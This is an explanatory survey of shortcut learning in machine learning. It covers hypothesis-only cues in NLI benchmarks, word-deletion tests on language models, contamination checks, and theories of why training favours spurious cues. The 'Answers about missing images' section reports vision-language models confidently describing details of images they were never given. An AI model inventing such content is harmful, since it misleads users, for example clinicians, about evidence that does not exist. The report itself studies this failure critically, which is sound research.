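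The cues came from how crowd workers wrote the items. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict the caption, they often used a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping. For a hypothesis that followed from the caption, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a purpose. The sample item in their instructions may have encouraged the last two habits, because its hypotheses described two running dogs as "animals outdoors" and as puppies running "to catch a stick".

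Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of those six it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6%. It did no better than guessing the most common label on the other four, so not every dataset for the task has this weakness.

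Gururangan and colleagues also divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They then tested three models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best got 93.4% of the easy SNLI items right and 72.7% of the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that applied the same rule as the classifier would have got every hard item wrong. Much of the best model's success must have come from the premise, or from cues that the classifier missed.

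### Removing the nouns

Those models were trained on each benchmark's own examples, so they could learn its quirks. Large language models are usually tested without this training, but the web text they learned from may include the test items or close variants of them. This is called contamination, and it could also explain why a model still answers correctly after an ablation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tried to find out which explanation is right.

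Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on MNLI and on ANLI, a later benchmark for the same task. ANLI's writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models, which made wording habits that give away the label less likely. The researchers then deleted whole classes of words from both sentences in each pair. Without its nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" becomes "Two are running through a". In earlier work, human readers found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

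A model that guesses among three labels still gets a third of the items right, so raw accuracy overstates how much performance survives. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps:

*R* = 100 × (*s*₁ − *c*) / (*s*₀ − *c*),

where *s*₀ is the score on intact items, *s*₁ is the score after the deletion and *c* is the score expected from guessing. An *R* of 100 means no loss, and an *R* of 0 means a fall to chance.

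Overusing one label distorts the results in the opposite direction. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI items, compared with 52% of the intact items. A model that does this gets poor results even if the scores it assigns to the labels still shift sensibly from item to item. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score across all items before choosing the highest-scoring label. This raised DeepSeek's *R* on MNLI from 22% to 49%. They could not make this correction for Mistral Large 3 or Grok 4.7, which return no label scores.

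The table shows *R* for each system. The last four columns concern new items described below.

| System | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New items in MNLI style, no nouns | New items without known cues, no nouns | MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | Without known cues, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 72 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
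| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

The systems that answer directly kept 36–72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. They include RoBERTa, an older and much smaller network that was trained on examples of the task. Size made little difference on MNLI. The two OLMo models kept almost the same share there, although one has more than four times as many parameters.

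Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. It was also the only system to do better on intact ANLI items than on intact MNLI items. These results are weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because they come from one model tested on 400 items per task.

The gap between the benchmarks might arise because ANLI items depend more on particular details, which would be a simpler explanation than cues in the hypotheses. Many ANLI premises are Wikipedia passages. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted only the numbers, the four models with downloadable parameters kept 96–98% of their original accuracy on MNLI but 65–71% on ANLI.

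### Memory, cues and background knowledge

If memory explained the results, models should cope better with text they had already seen. The OLMo models' training data are public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found matches for 21% of the MNLI premises and over 70% of the premises in the first two of ANLI's three rounds. Yet the models lost more of their performance on ANLI, whose source texts they were more likely to have seen.

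They also compared items whose premises the search found with items whose premises it did not. Of 80 comparisons, seven showed a reliable difference, not all in the same direction. With 95% confidence intervals, about four would show one by chance.

A second check for memorisation asked Qwen3.8-27B to fill in a masked word. On tasks with paired sentences it succeeded 43–70% of the time, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence rather than recalling it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the rates fell to 23–35%, and no benchmark stood out. A third check, based on the probability the models assigned to the rarest words in each item, suggested familiarity with ANLI's Wikipedia sources but not with the benchmark itself.

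These checks can't rule out memorisation. The search covered the data for OLMo 2, not the OLMo 3 models in the experiment, and it would have missed any reworded copy.

The new items are better evidence, because no model could have seen them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and used two other language models to write hypotheses for them. Of the 368 final items, 168 have hypotheses in MNLI's style, and 148 have hypotheses written under instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pair sentences from older and newer versions of Wikipedia articles. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those on which the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

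Without nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed in all seven models tested. The reversal makes sense if the cues were words like "no" and "not", which this deletion removes. But it also removes adjectives, and on MNLI itself, restoring them raised Qwen's *R* from 34% to 52%, about as much as restoring the adverbs, so negation can't account for the whole loss.

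Cues also seem to explain only part of the gap between MNLI and ANLI. On the new items without known cues, the models kept 37–57%. Grok 4.7 kept only slightly more than it did on ANLI, but each of the other seven kept at least 14 points more. The exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, because the new items are easier than those in either benchmark, most of the new items got a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses without known cues are longer.

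On MNLI itself, the evidence for the shortcut explanation is mixed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis divided its items into easy and hard ones with a hypothesis-only classifier, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. For Qwen and the two OLMo models, removing nouns lowered accuracy less on the easy items than on the hard ones, as the shortcut explanation predicts. For GPT-4o, it lowered accuracy 9.2 points more on the easy items, and for Mistral there was no reliable difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis acknowledge that the models they could access only through a provider may have memorised some of MNLI.

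They also found that the eight models correctly labelled 93–98% of the new items without known cues when the sentences were intact. So the models that still score well when the nouns are removed can also do the task when the usual cues are missing.

Results on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, show that a model's success without the evidence need not come from cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used 1,519 of its yes/no questions, which come with passages from the research literature. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better on recent test sets than always giving the more common answer. But when five language models answered without the passages, they kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance (measured by AUC), compared with 26–51% on MNLI without premises. The most likely explanation is that they had learned a lot of biomedicine. A pharmacologist could also answer many of these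 questions from memory, but that wouldn't show that she ignores the articles she is given.

### Answers about missing images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, so researchers can test them with the images removed entirely. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of the time 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, each model confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a Texas licence plate. When asked about the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle. After the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described details of the missing images 90–100% of the time.

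*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports similar rates of 57–75% for 14 models on a much larger set of questions with relevant, unrelated or blank images.

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images. Without them, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The multiple-choice instructions required the models to pick an option, so they could not decline to answer without breaking the rules. These results therefore measure how well the models can do from the text alone, not whether they invent an image when they are free to say that none is there.

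The most widely quoted result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

The radiologists were three residents, doctors still training in the specialty. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that they scored 66%, 70% and 77% on 200 cases. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports, so the text-only model had 100,000 examples from which to learn patterns in how GPT-4o writes questions. The result is a new version of the hypothesis-only baseline. It shows that a high score on ReXVQA can't establish skill at reading X-rays, but it doesn't show whether any other high-scoring model uses the images.

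Knowledge can explain text-only success here too, as it did in BioASQ. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) separate knowledge from patterns in the benchmark by training a text-only model on some of the questions and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which asks about space and objects in videos, this training raised the model's score by 17.9 points. The model could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, the same training brought almost no gain. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, and Brown and colleagues attribute most of that to knowledge.

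They also show that such patterns can distort measured progress. Training a video model on 10,000 questions in VSI-Bench's format raised its score by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so very little of the improvement depended on the videos.

Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. The researchers infer that the model works in two different ways, and that it exploits hidden patterns more fully when it acts as if an image were present. If so, benchmark designers who ask models to guess will miss some of the questions that can be answered without the image. But the instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which may have affected its accuracy. They did not examine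 the model's internal workings, and they describe their explanation as an inference that needs testing.

### Correcting for chance

The 70–80% figure is an average of Asadi and colleagues' "mirage score", which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Unlike Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's *R*, the mirage score does not correct for guessing. Suppose a model gets 80% on a four-option test with images and 60% without. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 75%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the ratio to (60 − 25)/(80 − 25), or 64%.

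To see where the difference comes from, suppose the model has some way to find the answer to a fraction *q* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then

*s* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*c*, so *q* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

In the example, *q* is 73% with images and 47% without. Dividing 47% by 73% gives 64%, the same as *R*. The mirage score is higher because lucky guesses count as retained performance. A model that could only guess without images would still have a mirage score of 31% on this test. On a yes/no test, if its accuracy with images were still 80%, its mirage score would be 62.5%. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes/no questions.

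Asadi and colleagues give enough figures to make the correction for three of the benchmarks. The last column is based on an assumed four options per question on MMMU-Pro and five on the other two.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
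| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

After the correction, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro keep roughly half of their performance when the images are removed, which is a serious problem for benchmarks of visual skill. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, keeps between a quarter and just over a third.

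Its figures also conflict with one of the main claims in *Mirage*. Asadi and colleagues write that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement that images brought. That would require every mirage score to exceed 50%, and two of Gemini 3 Pro's do not. (The counts may come from a different run than the one behind the claim.)

### Does the model ignore evidence that it has?

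Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, treats these results as further evidence that such models do not understand what they see. He predicts that many jobs that require visual understanding, such as architecture and film editing, are probably safe from AI until researchers develop entirely new techniques. Asadi and colleagues are more careful. They argue only that current tests often can't show whether a model has used an image, and they "do not claim that models never use images".

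A model that answers some questions correctly without the images can still use the images when it has them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 380 more of the 1,042 questions correctly with the images than without them. The text was the same both times, so the images must have made the difference.

When a model answers a question correctly both with and without the image, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the image when it had it. The model may have answered from the text both times, or it may have used the image and reached the same answer. In the example with scores of 80% and 60%, leaving luck aside, the image could have contributed to anything from a quarter of the correct answers the model gave with it to all of them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the related point that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a model that had the image relied on it.

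A missing image is also an unusual input. Models normally train on questions that come with the right images, so they may get little practice in declining to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a way to provide this practice, which reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, although the models then sometimes declined when they had a valid image. So models seem to invent descriptions at least partly because they fail to recognise when to abstain. That failure is dangerous in a hospital when an upload goes wrong, but a model that has it could still make good use of the images it receives.

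Researchers can test whether a model uses its evidence by changing the evidence instead of deleting it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, did this with a RoBERTa network trained on SNLI. They chose items that a simpler model had labelled correctly, in most cases probably from cues in the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis described a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original premise put her in a green field, and the new one put her in the Sahara. The hypothesis stayed the same, so a rule that used only the hypothesis and was right before the edit would be wrong after it.

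RoBERTa labelled 76–90% of the edited SNLI items correctly for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. It also got about 75% right on a second set of 300 items from a related task. Although its training data was full of cues, it had learned to use the premise, at least most of the time.

Other models use the premise less. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced each premise with one from a random other item, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label. They counted how often this changed a model's original prediction of entailment or contradiction. For models trained on a small benchmark called RTE, it did so at least 97% of the time. For models trained on MNLI, it did so only 47–82% of the time. In the remaining 18–53% of cases,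 the MNLI models do seem to have ignored evidence that they had.

Elazar and colleagues also found that success on part of the input is a poor guide to whether a model uses the rest when it is available. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, models did very well with part of the input missing. But when models trained on the full input received a mismatched passage, they changed at least about 98% of their answers. The effect was weaker for images. BLIP, a vision-language model, changed 65% of its answers to everyday questions about photographs when it got the wrong photograph, compared with 90% when it got the wrong question. A small part of that difference arises because the old answer sometimes fits the new photograph.

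A model that only checked for shared words could pass the replacement test, because random sentences share few words. Still, the test can reveal differences that a benchmark score does not show. When Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to the training data of one MNLI model, the share of its verdicts that changed after replacement rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy on the ordinary test stayed at 89.3%.

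## Why does training produce shortcuts?

A network learns a shortcut when a cue in the data predicts the right answer and training leads the network to rely on that cue. Sometimes the data alone explain this, because the shortcut is the most accurate rule available. But networks also learn shortcuts when the intended rule is at least as accurate, so in those cases something about the training must favour the shortcut.

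### When the shortcut is the best rule

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels in blurry photographs, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape points to the right answer in 80% of the photographs, and the background (grass or sand) does so in 95%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so a misleading shape is as common among cows on grass as among cows on sand, and likewise for camels.

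The best way to combine such cues is to add up their votes, with each vote weighted by the cue's log-odds. A cue that is right with probability *p* gets the weight

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

which is 1.39 for the shape and 2.94 for the background. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves that logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, arrives at these log-odds weights when it has unlimited data.

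When the cues conflict, it is always best to follow the background. The background is right and the shape wrong in 19% of the pictures, and the reverse is true in only 4%, so following the background is correct in 19 conflicts out of 23. The shape therefore affects only the confidence of the answer, which should be about 99% when the cues agree and 83% when they conflict.

The table shows how the two rules do when the background becomes less reliable than it was in training.

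| How often the background is right | 95% (as in training) | 85% | 50% (uninformative) | 5% (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best rule for the training data | 95% | 85% | 50% | 5% |
| Accuracy of the shape alone | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Relying on the background is not an error under the training objective. A network that relied on shape instead would score 15 points lower, both in training and on any test drawn from the same distribution.

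*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical case of this kind, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things the photograph did not show, so even an ideal classifier would have done better with the ink than without it.

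Because the weights add up, removing one shortcut can make a model worse on some inputs. Suppose the shape is right 90% of the time (a weight of 2.20), the background 95% (2.94), and a fence that usually appears with cows 80% (1.39). A cow on sand beside a fence gets 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.65, and because the total is positive, the model answers "cow". If someone edits the training pictures so that fences no longer predict the animal, the total becomes −0.74 and the model answers "camel". Alavi shows that as such edits cover more shortcuts, accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures never falls, though accuracy on other groups can.

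### Attraction, adoption and failure

A shortcut in the data, a model's use of it and a failure on new data are separate events, though people often treat them as one. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) distinguishes them using a model with only two cues, each worth +1 or −1. Li measures a cue by its correlation with the label, which is twice the cue's accuracy minus one. In the example with cows and camels, the correlation is *γ* = 0.6 for the shape and *ρ*(train) = 0.9 for the background.

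A shortcut attracts the model as long as *ρ*(train) is above zero. If the model already uses the intended cue and gives the shortcut no weight, a small increase in the shortcut's weight lowers the training loss, so training increases it.

Adoption means that the shortcut decides the answer whenever the cues conflict. When the intended cue is imperfect, this happens if *ρ*(train) is greater than *γ*. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. For a learner that simply picks whichever of the two rules does better on *n* training examples, Li shows that the chance of picking the shortcut is at least

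1 − exp(−*n*(*ρ*(train) − *γ*)² / 8).

With the correlations in the example and 500 pictures, that is already more than 99%.

Whether a model that uses the shortcut fails also depends on the new data. It does worse than the intended rule only if the shortcut's correlation in the new data, *ρ*(test), is below *γ*, and the extra error is then (*γ* − *ρ*(test))/2. That is 30 percentage points when the background is uninformative and 75 when it is reversed, as in the table. When the background is right 85% of the time, the model scores 10 points less than in training but still beats the intended rule. A tester who checked only whether the model did worse than the intended rule would find no failure, although the model uses the shortcut for every answer.

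Evidence that a model responds to a cue doesn't show that the cue determines its answers. Assuming a standard penalty on large weights, Li proves that if the intended cue is perfectly predictive, the shortcut gets some weight, but always less than the intended cue. The model then makes no errors even when the shortcut is reversed.

Li does not offer the model as a general explanation of shortcut learning. The model's reassuring result about perfect cues does not hold for larger models, since several experiments have found networks relying on a shortcut even when a perfect cue was available.

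### Simple cues

Standard training tends to find simple rules. Researchers had mostly regarded this tendency, called simplicity bias, as a reason why networks do well on new examples. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when simple and complex cues both predict the label.

They measured a cue's complexity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make full use of it. Their simplest cue is a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates the classes. In a "5-slab" cue, the number line has five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes takes four cuts.

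In one dataset, each example contained one simple cue and 49 independent complex ones, called 5-slab cues, and any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on this dataset, then scrambled the values of selected cues across the test examples. Scrambling the simple cue lowered the AUC from 1 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing, while scrambling all 49 complex cues left it at 1. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy when trained without the simple one.

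The same thing happened with pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph, where a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple cue right only 95% of the time, while each complex cue, with seven bands, was always right. The networks scored 94–95% on new examples and about 50% when the simple cue was scrambled, and a search over many training settings didn't change this. They scored 98–99.9% on the training examples, which is more than the simple cue alone allows, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions without learning the complex cues that would have let them classify those examples correctly.

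In this experiment, the shortcut lowered the networks' accuracy even on test data from the same distribution as the training data, so the two-cue calculation can't explain why the networks relied on it. Averaging several networks' predictions did not remove the problem, because each network relied on the same cue.

It is less clear how far the result extends beyond artificial data. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious cues in real data are usually the simple ones. That is plausible for grass and cows, but it is hard to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a cow in a photograph. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that earlier work lacked a general definition of a feature and supply one for networks with a single intermediate layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that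 the bias can do harm without any obvious shortcut, when one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

### Cues that are easy to extract

Simplicity is one of several things that can make a cue easy for a network to use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a cue indicates the label (its predictivity) from how easily a network can extract the cue from the input (its availability).

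Hermann and colleagues built each example in their main dataset from two numbers, a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most that often. They spread both across a list of 100 numbers and made the shortcut more available by scaling it up. Since the cues were correlated, even an ideal classifier would have made some use of the shortcut, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than the ideal classifier did.

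When a shortcut and the core cue were each right 90% of the time, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was right less often than the core cue. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core cue, the bias toward it grew as the researchers added layers. Models without non-linear steps between the layers showed little bias.

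Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how a cue's strength and reliability trade off in a very wide network with one intermediate layer. Let *a* be the cue's amplification and *μ* the distance, in standard deviations, from its average value in either class to the midpoint between the classes. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product *aμ*. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of 1.04. By this formula, the network becomes more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation uses several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, which may be very small near that threshold.

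In images, making a feature larger can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues made pictures containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the circle when the circle was larger, even if its colour was less predictive than the square's. In photographs of animals, the background usually covers more of the image than the animal does, which may be one reason networks use backgrounds.

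Experiments on Waterbirds support this. In this benchmark, networks have to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background (water or land) usually matches the bird. The bird itself was always a 99% reliable cue, but as the background became more predictive in the training data, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell sharply, and much faster than an ideal classifier's would. Removing parts of the background, enlarging the bird or taking away the background's colour raised accuracy on these birds.

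Hermann and colleagues could set predictivity and availability separately because they built the data. The two are harder to separate in trained networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability is higher when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label.

### The loss function

Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the loss on one example is

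ln(1 + *e*^(−*m*)),

where *m*, the margin, is the model's score in favour of the correct label. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training therefore keeps enlarging the margins after every answer is already correct. For linear models that can classify all their training examples correctly, earlier work had proved where this leads. The model approaches the "max-margin" solution, which gives every example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

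Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, argue that gradient-based training with cross-entropy loss is a cause of shortcuts. Each example in their artificial dataset consisted of 300 numbers. One was the label itself, so a model could classify every example correctly using that number alone. Another was a shortcut that was ten times as large and matched the label in 90% of the training data. The other 298 were random noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples got all of them right. On new data, where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, it scored below 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

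Training favours the shortcut because the model can use it with a smaller weight. A weight of 0.1 on the shortcut changes the score as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect cue, and adds only a hundredth as much to the sum of squared weights. The shortcut is wrong for about 100 of the training examples, but the model can memorise those from their noise. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it didn't. Puli and colleagues prove that the shortcut will very probably have more influence than the perfect cue when exceptions are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there is enough noise for the model to memorise the exceptions.

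This explains why Li's result about perfect cues is too reassuring when applied to larger models. Li's two cues are equally large, and there is no noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Linear models also showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments, where no cue was perfect and the examples had no added noise. Under those conditions, a linear model can compensate for a larger cue by giving it a smaller weight.

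Puli and colleagues then used losses that rise again once a margin passes some threshold. These losses encourage equal margins for all examples, which a model can achieve by using only the perfect cue. Using the shortcut makes the margins unequal because it raises some and lowers others. With one of these losses, the linear model's accuracy on the new data was nearly perfect.

They also tried four such losses on real benchmarks. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group of test items it handled worst.

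| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Standard loss | Four altered losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond? | Gender | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | Is the comment toxic? | Mentions of demographic groups | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

The figures average only two training runs, and the standard loss gave quite different results in the two CelebA runs. All four losses helped on all three benchmarks, but error rates in the worst group were still 17–32%. The loss function therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. With the standard loss, changing two other training settings, the size of the training steps and the penalty on large weights, moved CelebA's worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think large values of both also keep the margins from growing.

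They doubt that simplicity bias fully explains shortcuts, because it describes what networks learn early in training but does not explain why they fail to learn the better cue later. In their own example, the shortcut and the perfect cue are equally simple. Shah and colleagues, however, take almost the opposite view of margins and link reliance on a single cue to small ones. A network would have to use all the cues in their data together to get large margins, and the networks they trained used only one. Both accounts can be right about their own datasets. A network can get large margins easily from a very strong shortcut, but when many cues are equally strong, it gets larger margins by combining them. Neither experiment shows which situation is more common in photographs or text.

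### Networks that differ only by chance

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained in the same way often fail in different ways, so the data and the training procedure don't fully determine which cues a network uses. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

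They illustrate the idea with a standard epidemic model. Infections initially grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference. An infection rate of 0.3 per day with 10 infectious days fits the same counts as a rate of 0.7 with 2 days, since both give 0.2. But the first epidemic would peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%. A program that fits the early counts will return one pair or the other depending on its starting guess.

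D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training 50 copies of a network called ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. They averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was not useful for predicting its score on the altered photographs.

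Two copies gave different answers, on average, for 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, compared with 16% in ImageNet. A larger network trained on far more images was more accurate and more consistent, but its copies still gave different answers for 25% of the ObjectNet pictures.

Reliance on a particular shortcut can also depend on the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and all of them did about equally well on the ordinary test. The researchers then had each version rate whether "a doctor is walking" was closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the real share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some versions but only 0.3 in others.

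A robustness failure in one network is evidence about that network, so a claim about the training method needs several runs. But chance does not explain most of the failure on pixelated photographs. The copies differed from one another by a few points, while their average fell by 56 points, so whatever caused the drop must have affected all of them.

### Shortcuts without labels

The experiments so far used labelled examples, and a label gives a network very little information about why it is correct. A network might learn richer features without labels. Developers of many current systems first train a network on raw data without labels, which is called unsupervised training, and then adapt it to particular tasks.

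Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in unsupervised networks in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). Their method identifies which pairs of regions in two images contribute to the similarity a network computes between them. For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, relied on a text logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to match altered copies of the same image, relied on the truck itself. All three networks could have used the logo, so the difference must come from how they had learned.

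Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that text inside images helps CLIP match them with captions. SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different weakness. In photographs of people holding fish, they responded to the people and hardly at all to the fish. These networks learn by matching randomly cropped copies of each image, and they can do this using only a person in the middle of the picture.

To see whether this mattered, the researchers trained simple classifiers on top of each network and tested them on images where the shortcut no longer helped.

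| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The losses are modest, but they count against the idea that labels cause the shortcuts. The network trained on labels lost the least on fish, perhaps because detecting fish had helped it predict its labels. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of CLIP that responded most to text, its accuracy with the added logos rose to 85.0%.

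Their medical example is less clear. They used PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images, to build a classifier for COVID-19 in chest X-rays. It wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative X-rays from one of its two sources, though that is only 10 images out of 25. PubMedCLIP represented COVID-19 images as similar because of text printed on them. But all the COVID-19 cases came from this same source, while about 94% of the negative training images came from the other one. The labelled data therefore also allowed a shortcut, since an image's source helped predict its label, much as the hospital did in the pneumonia study. BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, stresses that many specialised systems start from the same general network,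 so a flaw in it can spread to all of them.

A clear example of a shortcut involves neither labels nor a neural network. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a program that inspects factory products by measuring how much each new image differs, pixel by pixel, from images of faultless items. It missed 4% of defective products. When they switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smoothed away some of the fine graininess, it missed 26%. Part of its score had come from that graininess rather than the defects. When they blurred all the images first, the program performed almost the same with both methods.

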